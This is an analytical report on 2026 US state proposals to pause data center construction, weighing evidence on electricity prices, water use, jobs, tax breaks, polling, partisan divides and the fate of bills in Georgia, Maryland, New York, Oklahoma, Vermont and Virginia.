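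In the December 2025 auction, the monitor traced $6.5 billion to data centers, about $6.2 billion of it to ones not yet built, Utility Dive reports. Some of these may never open. By November 2026, utilities in the region had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM's planned extra purchase of capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later that month, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*.

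Because prices follow forecast demand, a pause could in principle lower bills before it stopped any construction. Virginia's HB 1515 would probably have had little such effect, because it would have let projects with approved site plans go ahead, and those presumably make up much of the demand that PJM expects in the next few years.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House on March 4, 2026, to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. Data centers and households depend on the same capacity auction, so demand from data centers raises prices for households. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation or get their capacity through a separate auction with 15-year contracts. His proposal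 resembles the idea behind Maryland's HB 120, but without the construction ban or the requirement for gas and nuclear plants.

### Why other studies find that growth lowers rates

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, however, compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, while they generally rose in states where demand shrank. The pattern held up in a regression, a statistical test that separates the effects of several factors, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The likely reason, given in the first row of the table, is that most grid spending in those years went to replacing old equipment, and more sales meant more customers to share the cost.

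The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory's data end in 2024, before the first of PJM's very high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The laboratory also studied all growth in demand, not only growth from data centers. And cheap power may have caused some of that growth, since companies that use a lot of power have good reason to expand where it is cheap and plentiful.

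*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review by Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), reports that residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it since 2019. In Virginia, inflation-adjusted prices had been falling, but they rose in 2025. The review attributes the increases to a mix of regional causes, including storm damage, aging equipment and the price of natural gas, rather than to growing demand alone.

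Google's philanthropic arm supported the review, which covers evidence on both sides. The strongest evidence for the industry is a study of hyperscale data centers in California, Mississippi, Oregon and Virginia. It found that the data centers either had no effect on other customers or paid more than their own cost of service. A typical 100 MW site paid about $3.4 million more than that cost in 2025, and the study projects $6.1 million by 2030. The 2025 margin is thin, at about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site running at full power all year, and a moderately expensive new transmission line could eliminate it.

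Critics reply that studies like this can miss costs that utilities have shifted to other customers. A data center may pay for its own substation but not for larger lines farther away, which the utility can describe as improvements for everyone. Many data centers also buy power under confidential contracts, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover the cost of serving them. One analysis in the review found that ratepayers in seven PJM states, including Virginia, paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers.

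Virginia's legislative audit shows how both sides can be partly right. An independent study of electricity rates, commissioned for JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), found that data centers were paying their full cost of service. But JLARC also expected growth in demand to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's costs by 2040, after inflation. A study of how costs are divided doesn't measure whether the total has grown. In the last row of the table, for example, the data center pays the same $117 as everyone else, so no one subsidizes it, but everyone's rate has gone up.

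JLARC's estimate is a range because it covers two scenarios, and George Mason University (2026) gives the figures for each. Household bills would rise by about $7 a month by 2030 and $14 by 2040 if Virginia met only half of the expected demand growth, or by about $23 and $37 if it met all of it. This is the best evidence that slower growth would save Virginians money. But a two-year pause might only postpone the growth, and JLARC made its estimate before regulators approved Dominion's new rate class for very large customers, which should shift some of the cost to those customers.

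The sponsors' complaint about bills is well supported in Maryland and Virginia, though some campaigners probably overstated it. PJM's auctions do not set capacity prices in the other four states. In Vermont, which has no large data centers, the complaint was about a future risk. In Georgia, the effect on bills depends largely on whether Georgia Power gets the customers it is building for.

### Is 5 million gallons of water a day realistic?

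JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia use about as much water as a large office building, or less. A few use far more, and some use less than a typical household. The amount depends on a site's size, how densely it packs its computers and how it cools them.

Senator Becca White of Vermont has put the water use of one large AI data center at 5 million gallons a day. The source of her figure is unclear, but a rough check is possible. Many large sites cool themselves by evaporating water, and each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 100 MW data center cooled entirely this way would evaporate just under 1 million gallons a day, so one using 5 million gallons would have to draw roughly 500 MW.

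The claim could therefore be true of the largest AI campuses, but only if they use the type of cooling that consumes the most water. It was a poor guide to what Vermont might face, because a site that size would need more than half as much power as the whole state uses at its peak. Even the larger project once planned for St. Albans, at 50 MW, could have evaporated only about half a million gallons a day.

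Yearly averages can understate peak demand for water, though. Data centers evaporate the most water in hot weather, often when rivers are low and households are watering their lawns. A site that uses 365 million gallons a year averages 1 million a day, but if it needs evaporative cooling only in the three warmest months, the local water system has to be able to supply about 4 million a day in those months. Vermont's vetoed H.727 would have addressed this by stopping withdrawals from rivers and lakes in a drought.

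Power plants use water as well. A nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and must shed the rest. If it uses cooling towers, it can evaporate around twice as much water per MWh as the data center it supplies, even if the data center is cooled entirely by evaporation. An efficient gas plant uses much less, and wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. HB 120 would have put the data center and its gas or nuclear plant side by side, possibly drawing on the same river. Elsewhere, the power plant may use water in another county or state.

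Closed-loop systems that cool with air use much less water on site but usually need more power, especially on hot days. Oklahoma's new groundwater law and H.727 both favored closed loops, which makes sense where wells are running low but less sense where water is plentiful and the grid is short of capacity.

JLARC concluded that data centers' water use in Virginia was sustainable for now but growing, and that officials could manage it better. Environmental groups objected that the audit had not properly assessed the industry's effects, according to WVTF's *Data center report shows high cost of Virginia’s high tech future* (2024). The disagreement may be partly about scale, since Virginia as a whole has plenty of water but some places depend on limited groundwater. The state regulates how much a water utility may take from a river or aquifer, but JLARC found less oversight of how a community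 divides the available water among its users. A statewide moratorium aimed at shortages in a few counties would also pause projects where water is plentiful, although a state rule could help where local officials put winning a project ahead of protecting their wells.

### Many builders, few permanent workers

Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a data center site at the height of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. Once open, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. The larger St. Albans project would have followed the same pattern. By the industry's figures, the 100 permanent jobs that Governor Mills expected at the mill in Jay, Maine, look optimistic for an 82 MW project, but not impossible.

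JLARC estimated that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in labor income and $9.1 billion in economic output to Virginia each year. Most of this comes from construction, so the total depends on companies continuing to build. A moratorium would therefore eliminate jobs fairly quickly, as the unions in Maryland and New York argued. An electrician or pipefitter who moves from site to site can make a career of temporary jobs. But a town that approves one data center gets the construction jobs only once, and many of the workers may come from elsewhere.

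Newer figures for permanent jobs come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Operators using the exemption reported 1,610 net new jobs in fiscal year 2025, for a total of 9,395. They also reported investing $48.6 billion that year, or about $30 million for each new job. The state did not check these figures.

The department's report also estimates that data centers supported 22,107 additional jobs elsewhere in the economy, or a little over two for each direct job. The PwC study that the industry cited in Maryland implied about four. These ratios depend heavily on assumptions about what data centers buy. Virginia's analysts adjusted their model so that electricity made up 40 percent of the industry's inputs, which probably lowered the result because power plants employ few people relative to their revenue.

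### Counties gain while the state gives up revenue

The case for data centers is stronger on local taxes than on jobs. Their expensive computers can generate a lot of revenue for a county that taxes business property, and they add few children to local schools. JLARC found that the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with fairly mature data center markets. The share varies partly because some localities have cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centers.

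Poorer rural areas could benefit most from data centers, but they often lack the power supply and large, flat sites that developers want. JLARC suggested they may have a better chance of attracting data centers that train AI, because these do not have to be near customers. A drawback of a statewide pause is that it would apply equally to crowded suburbs and to rural counties that have been trying for years to attract an employer.

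States give up a great deal of revenue by exempting data centers from sales tax. Data centers accounted for 42 percent of Virginia's spending on economic incentives over a decade, according to WHRO. The state's tax department puts the value of the exemption at $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025, up from $1.29 billion the year before. JLARC's estimate for 2024 was lower, at about $1 billion, up from $685 million in 2023, Virginia Business reports. The tax department's figures include local taxes, which may explain the difference.

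Virginia's economic development agency estimated that the investments and jobs of fiscal year 2025 would bring in $3.07 billion in taxes over five years, or about $1.60 for every dollar of the sales tax exemption. But $2.08 billion of that would go to local governments and only $0.99 billion to the state. At Virginia's state sales tax rate of 4.3 percent, the state's part of the exemption was about $1.4 billion. So the state budget probably loses money even on this favorable estimate, while the counties that host data centers gain far more than they lose.

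Whether the exemption leaves state and local governments better off also depends heavily on how much of the investment would not happen without it. By the agency's own method, that share must be at least about 77 percent for them to gain. They would gain about $0.6 billion over five years from the exemption for 2025 at the state's figure of 90 percent, but lose about $2.4 billion at the 30 percent that auditors estimated for Georgia.

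Neither percentage is easy to verify, because no one can observe where a company would have built under a different tax law. Companies might be willing to come to Virginia without a tax break because of its existing cluster of data centers. But most competing states offer similar exemptions, and data center representatives, who have an obvious interest in keeping Virginia's, unanimously told JLARC that ending it would hurt the state's ability to attract new projects and keep existing ones. The agency's calculation also leaves out any local incentives, so the counties' gains may be smaller than they appear.

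## Why opposition crossed party lines

Legislators from both parties wanted to pause new data centers in early 2026, but they almost never sponsored the same bill. Of the 47 sponsors of the bills in the six states, only Jordan Ridley, a Georgia Republican, co-sponsored a bill led by the other party, HB 1012.

| Bill | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, HB 1012 | 4 | 1 |
| Georgia, HB 1059 | 5 | 0 |
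| Maryland, HB 120 | 0 | 4 |
| New York, S9144 and A10141 | 25 | 0 |
| Oklahoma, SB 1488 | 0 | 2 |
| Vermont, S.205 | 5 | 0 |
| Virginia, HB 1515 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 7 |

PRIA's *Local government; construction or development of new data centers* lists Ridley with four Democrats, one more than signed the bill when Romman filed it. BillTrack50 (2026) listed 13 sponsors of New York's Senate bill in April, and its page on the Assembly bill listed 12 more. New York accounts for most of the Democrats' lead, and without it the count is 15 to 7. The table leaves out a bill by Georgia Senator Jaha Howard, a Democrat. *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026) describes that bill as a one-year ban combined with limits on secrecy agreements.

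Republicans and Democrats mostly sponsored pauses in different states, and each party did so both where it held power and where it didn't. Republicans sponsored a pause in Oklahoma, which they control, and in Maryland, where they are a small minority. Democrats sponsored pauses in three states where they have a majority and in Georgia, where they are in the minority.

Legislators usually voted along party lines, as they did on Maine's pause and on the override of Vermont's veto. They agreed much more readily about who should pay for the grid. Oklahoma's House passed its bill on that subject 92–2.

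### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

Republican and Democratic voters disagreed less about data centers than their legislators did. Articles often mention that about 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data center in their community. The law firm McGuireWoods, for example, cites only "recent polls" for the figure in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

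The figure of 71 percent opposition almost certainly comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). From March 2 to 18, 2026, Gallup asked adults whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed, 23 percent somewhat opposed, 20 percent somewhat in favor and 7 percent strongly in favor. Fewer people, 53 percent, opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

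Two other polls also produced a figure of 71 percent, but on different questions. *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, from Pluribus News, reports a national Marquette Law School survey in which 71 percent of voters thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of respondents in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers. The Ohio poll is the most relevant to the bills because its question was about a pause, and people who oppose a data center nearby may still accept one in the next county.

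Gallup's figure also depends on the answers it offered respondents. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found only 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor. The other 30 percent or so took neither side, an option Gallup did not offer. Gallup's mention of AI probably matters less. The polling firm Change Research asked about local construction with and without mentioning AI, and the answers hardly differed.

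A fair estimate is that about 70 percent of people oppose a local data center when they have to choose. The share who are strongly opposed varies less between pollsters, at 48 percent in Gallup's poll and 44 percent in Annenberg's summer survey.

### How opinion changed, and how the parties differ

In March 2025, voters favored data centers in their local area by 51 percent to 26, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By December they opposed them by 52 percent to 36, and by April 2026 by 65 percent to about 25. Support for building data centers somewhere in the United States also fell, from 65 percent to about 36.

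Other pollsters found the same trend at different levels. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, a survey of 1,100 likely voters, found that opposition rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a rise from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and the summer.

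Sponsors filed the six bills between early January and early February, when opposition to new data centers was well below its later level and Gallup had never asked about the subject. They may have been responding to angry constituents, but they could not yet cite a national majority as large as the one that sponsors of later bills can.

The party split is similar in three of the 2026 polls:

| Poll | Dates | Respondents | All opposed | Democrats | Republicans |
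|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | 56% strongly | 39% strongly |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters | 65% | 73–76% | 53–55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 69% | 54% |

Gallup found that most people in every party group opposed a local data center, but the table shows only the percentages who were strongly opposed. Change Research asked two versions of its question, so the table gives its results as ranges.

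Most Republicans in these polls oppose a data center near them, but Democrats are more likely to oppose one and feel more strongly about it. The gap is wider on national policy. In April, about half of Republicans still supported building data centers across the country, compared with less than a quarter of Democrats. A Republican legislator can therefore find plenty of support among constituents for stopping one project, but much less for stopping all of them.

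One poll casts doubt on whether most Republicans oppose data centers in their area. In July, Politico and the firm Public First asked about a data center within 3 miles of people's homes. Only 33 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters were opposed, compared with 53 percent of Kamala Harris's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The lower Republican opposition may be due to the wording or the choice of answers, because "within 3 miles" seems unlikely to worry people less than "your area".

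Neither party has an obvious advantage on the issue. When the Rainey Center, a think tank, asked voters which party they trusted on data centers, each party got 38 percent.

### Different reasons for the same demand

Both parties raise many of the same complaints, though the list of people who raise them is not identical:

| Complaint | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Power bills | Krueger (New York), Howard (Georgia) | Sacchieri (Oklahoma), Hufstetler (Georgia) |
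| Loss of farmland | Romman (Georgia), Kelles (New York) | Green (Oklahoma) |
| Secrecy agreements | Howard (Georgia) | Sacchieri (Oklahoma), Fisher (Maryland) |
| Tax breaks | Lucas (Virginia) | Brass (Georgia), Shaw (Oklahoma) |
| Climate change | Krueger and Kelles (New York) | None of the seven sponsors made it a main argument |
| AI itself | White (Vermont), Sanders (US Senate) | DeSantis (governor of Florida) |

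Power bills are probably the easiest complaint for politicians to share. In a December 2025 Change Research poll, 88 percent of voters were at least somewhat concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices. Howard called affordability "the core of the issues we hear from our constituents" in a press release that Urwin quotes. Krueger made the same case in Food & Water Watch's *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium*, and also objected to fossil fuels and "headache-inducing noise pollution". The evidence for the complaint about bills is stronger in some states than in others.

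When Gallup asked opponents of data centers in April to explain their views in their own words, half mentioned the resources the centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills, so those bills may not be what turns most people against a project. A similar share mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise.

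Opposition to a local data center also varies more with concern about the environment than with concern about energy. Among people who worry about the quality of the environment, 78 percent oppose a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who don't. Among people who worry about the price and availability of energy, 73 percent are opposed, compared with 65 percent of those who don't.

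Concerns about water and farmland have led to some unusual alliances. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, describes conservative ranchers and farmers working with left-leaning environmental groups as developers look for land in rural areas. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity challenged well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family who was running for the county commission as a Republican, said farmers and ranchers there were also worried about their water rights.

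Property rights are a more awkward argument for conservatives because both the farmer who wants to sell land and the neighbor who wants quiet can claim them. Oklahoma legislators cited property rights when they rejected Shaw's bill.

### Climate divides the parties, and so does what comes after a pause

New York's February bill, *An act to amend the environmental conservation law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), declares the growth of data centers "inconsistent with New York's climate commitments". It also argues that even data centers running on renewable power do harm, because they take up new wind and solar capacity that could have replaced fossil fuels. Maryland's Republicans, by contrast, wanted new gas or nuclear capacity beside every new data center.

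Moratoriums could attract both parties yet produce few joint bills partly because people can agree to stop building without agreeing on what should happen next. Someone who wants solar panels and someone who wants a reactor can both support a plain two-year pause, each hoping to win that argument later. Maryland's bill specified in advance what should follow the pause, and it lost environmentalists' support as a result.

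Distrust of large companies is easier for left and right to share. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said rural Texans resented being told there was no money for schools by people who were "giving billions to data centers". On the right, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), argued that ignoring the issue had hurt politicians in the August primaries. The left also has an older complaint about who has to live beside industry. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the current movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI facility.

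### Is it really about AI?

Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that data centers have come to represent larger worries about AI, such as lost jobs and the power of tech billionaires. Residents can attend a zoning hearing, but they have little influence over how a company releases a chatbot. Becca White, who sponsored Vermont's bill, expressed a similar concern when she told New England Public Media that the rollout of AI and its infrastructure was at "an extremely scary place" and needed to slow down.

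The polls offer only limited support for the idea that fear of AI drove the increase in opposition. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while views of AI hardly changed. In the summer, 39 percent expected AI to harm the country over the next decade, down from 42 percent in the spring. People who used AI heavily were much more optimistic about it than people who never used it, but about as likely to oppose a local data center (60 and 64 percent).

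AI may still be part of the background. Two thirds of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate it, and general unease may make people quicker to believe the worst about a project. Some activists also oppose data centers because they oppose AI. But *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) points out that AI is almost absent from state bills, which deal with data centers as buildings that use power and water. A bill about noise and electricity can therefore win votes from people who like AI.

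### Which officials opposed local projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs that tracks opposition to data centers, published the best-known count of local officials by party. In disputes over large projects from May 2024 to March 2025, about 55 percent of the local officials who publicly opposed the projects were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. Republicans tended to object to tax breaks and strain on the grid, and Democrats to environmental effects.

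This doesn't show that Republican officials are more hostile to data centers. Developers need large, cheap sites, which are often in rural counties where Republicans hold most of the offices. A fair comparison would also count the officials in each party who supported the projects.

The study is also probably the source of an estimate that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. McGuireWoods still used that figure in August 2026, when it was well out of date.

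### Republicans: the White House against some of the states

The sharpest Republican disagreement is between national and state politicians. President Trump sees data centers as essential to competing with China, and his administration is helping companies build them and connect them to power plants. In August, Trump said any mayor or governor should want one because "the jobs are enormous", though he admitted the industry needed some help with public relations.

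In December 2025, Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, proposed letting local governments refuse large data centers and stopping utilities from charging residents more because of them. Florida's 2026 law gives communities that power to refuse. DeSantis also defended states' right to regulate AI when Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025.

Republicans in Congress have mostly stayed closer to the White House than Republicans in state legislatures. Bernard finds them less willing to back bills about the harms of data centers, except bills on electricity costs. Trump has endorsed the idea that data centers should cover their own costs, which makes it a safe position for Republicans who want to act on the issue. His endorsement may also explain why cost rules passed so easily in Republican states that would not consider a pause.

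Governors have had to adjust to the opposition. Greg Abbott of Texas, who had paused grid connections, also promised to seek an end to the state's tax break, which is worth more than $1 billion a year.

### Democrats: a federal moratorium against jobs and investment

On March 25, 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a matching bill in the House. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country until Congress had passed laws to:

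- ensure the safety and welfare of workers and the public, which Bernard describes as requiring comprehensive AI safety laws;
- prevent higher utility bills and environmental harm;
- create union jobs.

The bill also includes export controls on computing equipment and would require quarterly reports from the secretary of energy.

The federal bill set far more demanding conditions for ending its ban than any of the six states' bills did. New York's February bill, for instance, required only that two state agencies finish their work. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI safety law, so the federal ban could have lasted indefinitely. It would also have stopped upgrades to existing sites, which most of the state bills did not restrict. The federal bill has not become law, and was never likely to under a president who wants more data centers built.

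The condition about union jobs seems meant to address a problem for Democrats. Building trades unions, many of them Democratic allies, have members working on many data center projects and are recruiting apprentices to keep up. Levy reports that union members often answer residents' complaints at crowded council meetings, while executives rarely do. The promise of good jobs under a future law would do little for electricians left out of work during the ban.

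Democratic governors have looked for a compromise. In Maine, Janet Mills accepted the case for a moratorium but would not give up the construction jobs in Jay. In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro had generally supported data centers until a Republican opponent attacked him as too favorable to tech companies. He then signed an order with new limits, according to Brookings. McGuireWoods says the state's rules require developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local consent before the state issues a permit. That approach lets a governor keep the projects that towns want, but it gives neighboring towns no say.

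### The companies promise to be good neighbors

Technology companies have tried to answer complaints both parties share. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for power to cover the cost of serving its data centers, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. In March, it joined the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge on electricity prices.

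Voters seem open to these promises but doubtful that companies will keep them. In the Rainey Center's polling, 61 percent wanted Congress to turn the pledge into binding law, and only 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough. Two thirds wanted developers to sign agreements on community benefits before construction starts.

The same polling found that support rose by a net 31 points when people learned that modern data centers recycle their water, but the respondents heard no counterargument. At a public hearing, someone would probably ask how much more electricity the recycling system needs. The pledges also do little for people who don't want a row of large buildings across the road.

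### Fewer bills to attract data centers

The share of bills offering new or larger incentives has fallen quickly, according to counts by Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group called the Halt the Harm Network. About 98 of 308 bills (32 percent) from the few years up to mid-2025 would have created or increased incentives, compared with about 54 of 473 bills (11 percent) in the 2026 legislatures.

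The two sets of bills probably overlap a little, since some of the 2026 legislatures began meeting in early 2025. The earlier set also covers a longer period. But incentive bills fell by almost half while the total number of bills rose by half, a change too large for those problems to explain. The drop may even understate the shift, because some of the newer incentives reward companies for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat.

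Almost 90 percent of the later bills were meant to address or investigate problems with data centers. Some covered concerns that earlier bills rarely did, such as nondisclosure agreements and the cost of cleaning up an abandoned site.

By the end of July 2026, the legislatures had enacted far fewer measures, 47 in all. Of these, 16 regulated data centers, 9 cut existing incentives and 12 called for data or a study. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025.

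### Did data centers affect the November 2026 elections?

A Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, summarized by Brookings, found that candidates in both parties had gone from mostly positive comments about data centers to negative ones. Republican candidates were more negative than Democratic candidates, although Republican voters are less opposed than Democratic voters. That may be an effect of where developers want to build. The attacks also seem to have depended on who was in office, as challengers in both parties accused incumbents of being too close to the industry.

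Several candidates who supported a pause won their elections. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, also favors one. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown returned to the US Senate after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Democrats also won a third seat on Georgia's five-member Public Service Commission, which gives them control for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

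It is hard to know how much data centers contributed to these results. Ruddock, who favors local moratoriums, concedes that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Democrats did well almost everywhere, with a net gain of 262 state legislative seats by November 5. In Emerson's July poll, voters most often named the economy and threats to democracy as their top issue. Those who named the economy may have had higher power bills in mind, but also the price of groceries and gas. The Georgia commission election is the most suggestive evidence that data centers mattered, because the commission's main job is regulating electricity, but its Democratic candidates also benefited from the national swing.

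The promises may also have less effect than they suggest. Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, had called for a pause until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, but it will already be in session when she takes office in January.

Local ballot measures are much better evidence, because voters were deciding on data centers and little else. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia, reports that voters favored limits in 40 of 41 contests on November 3. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including 5 full bans, 12 partial bans and 3 six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a review requirement. The list may be incomplete, since it includes only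 four measures in Maine, where eight towns reportedly adopted bans that day.

These places are not typical of the country. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of them, according to Mahoney, so the votes mostly took place where people had already organized. Nine were nonbinding.

Even so, the margins are hard to explain without Republican votes. Mahoney puts the overall vote against data center development at 77 percent. Jessica Baker of Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that supported successful charter amendments in ten cities and villages, listed several Ohio measures that passed with more than 70 percent. In a town where voters are split evenly between the parties, a measure needs at least 40 percent of each party to reach 70 percent.

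Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and affiliated groups spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona. Ruddock thinks the spending achieved little. Three more local measures to prohibit data centers were scheduled for December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

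## How the six proposals compare, and why five stalled

Legislators used the word "moratorium" for different measures. One of Georgia's two bills would have paused local permits for eight months, while Maryland's would have banned construction with no end date.

| Bill | Size threshold | Who would have had to stop | What would have ended the pause | What it would have spared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
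| Georgia, HB 1012 | None | Local governments | March 1, 2027 | Permits issued before July 1, 2026 | Died in committee |
| Georgia, HB 1059 | None | Local governments | December 31, 2028 | Permits issued before July 1, 2026 | Died in committee |
| Maryland, HB 120 | None | Builders, and state and local governments | A second law requiring new gas or nuclear capacity beside each data center | Projects with every permit | Died in committee after a hearing |
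| New York, S9144 and A10141 | 20 MW | State and local governments | New rules and any needed rate orders, after at least three years and 90 days | Permit renewals and changes | Legislature passed a one-year bill instead, and the governor ordered a different pause |
| Oklahoma, SB 1488 | 100 MW | Builders | November 1, 2029 | Smaller sites | Died in committee without a hearing |
| Vermont, S.205 | More than 100 MW of new AI load | Builders and operators | July 1, 2030 | Load for other uses | Died in committee |
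| Virginia, HB 1515 | None | Local governments | July 1, 2028, or an empty queue if sooner | Projects with final local approval | Carried over to 2027 |

Unlike a ban on approvals, a ban on construction can stop a developer who already has permits, unless the bill exempts permitted projects, as Maryland's did. Nixon Peabody's *New York State proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls New York's February bill potentially "one of the most expansive" in the country. That description seems fair, although Vermont's pause would probably have lasted longer and Maryland's would have covered smaller sites.

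### A 30 MW project and a 300 MW project

Suppose two developers plan AI data centers, one of 30 MW and one of 300 MW. Neither has a permit on July 1, 2026, and neither completes an application in the next two weeks. Both need local approval and a state environmental permit that officials can refuse. The table shows when each bill's pause would have ended for them if the bill had become law unchanged by July 1. The last row shows the order Governor Hochul signed on July 14.

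| Measure | 30 MW project | 300 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, HB 1012 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Georgia, HB 1059 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| Maryland, HB 120 | No date | No date |
| New York, February bill | Late September 2029 at the earliest | Late September 2029 at the earliest |
| Oklahoma, SB 1488 | Not paused | November 2029 |
| Vermont, S.205 | Not paused | July 2030 |
| Virginia, HB 1515 | July 2028 | July 2028 |
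| New York, governor's order | Not paused | When the state finishes its study, perhaps mid-2027 |

The Vermont and Oklahoma bills and New York's order don't cover the smaller project. Exempting it makes sense if the aim is to protect a town from an enormous campus, but less sense if the aim is to limit demand on the grid, because ten 30 MW data centers can draw as much power as one of 300 MW.

The larger developer might also have split the project into separate data centers. Four 75 MW data centers would each have been below Oklahoma's threshold, but staying under New York's 20 MW threshold would have taken 16. Splitting would be less practical for a company that wants to train one large model on thousands of linked chips.

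The dates probably overstate the delay for a project that is also waiting for power. The Georgia and Virginia bills did not stop utilities from planning connections. Some customers in Northern Virginia face a seven-year wait, so the 300 MW developer could have waited in the queue during the two-year pause and lost little time. The 30 MW developer might have lost more, since a smaller project often needs fewer grid upgrades and can connect sooner.

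In New York, a data center designed to stay under 50 MW could still be paused. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) warns that it could face a 20 MW threshold if Hochul and the legislature reach a compromise. The Act's current wording would exempt it if construction had already started.

### Most statewide pauses stalled

By March 2026, MultiState had counted 14 bills in 11 states to pause new data centers statewide, and none had passed the chamber where it was introduced. The five stalled proposals were therefore typical, and New York's most needs explaining.

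None of the five stalled bills got a roll-call vote, so nobody knows how many legislators would have supported a pause. Any explanation of why they stalled is therefore partly guesswork.

Sponsors' minority status could explain only two of the five stalled bills. In Maryland, the four Republican sponsors needed the votes of many Democrats, and in Georgia, nearly all the sponsors were Democrats. The other three bills came from the majority party. In Oklahoma, Republican leaders gave a Republican's bill no hearing, and in Vermont, the Democratic chair of the committee was wary of a bill from five fellow Democrats. In Minnesota, Senator Jen McEwen, whose party narrowly controlled the state Senate, also said that requests for a hearing on her two-year pause had been denied, according to S&P Global (2026).

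Even in short sessions, legislators had enough time to pass other data center bills. FastDemocracy's *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* (2026) dates the introduction of Virginia's HB 1515 to January 23, and the House set the bill aside only two weeks later. New York's Act went from introduction to final passage in three days.

New York's longer session may also have helped its bills. Of the six legislatures, only New York's had a regular session that ran into June, by which time opposition to data centers had grown and the November election was closer. MultiState reported in March that New York's February bills had not moved. If the session had ended in early April, as Georgia's did, they would probably have died too.

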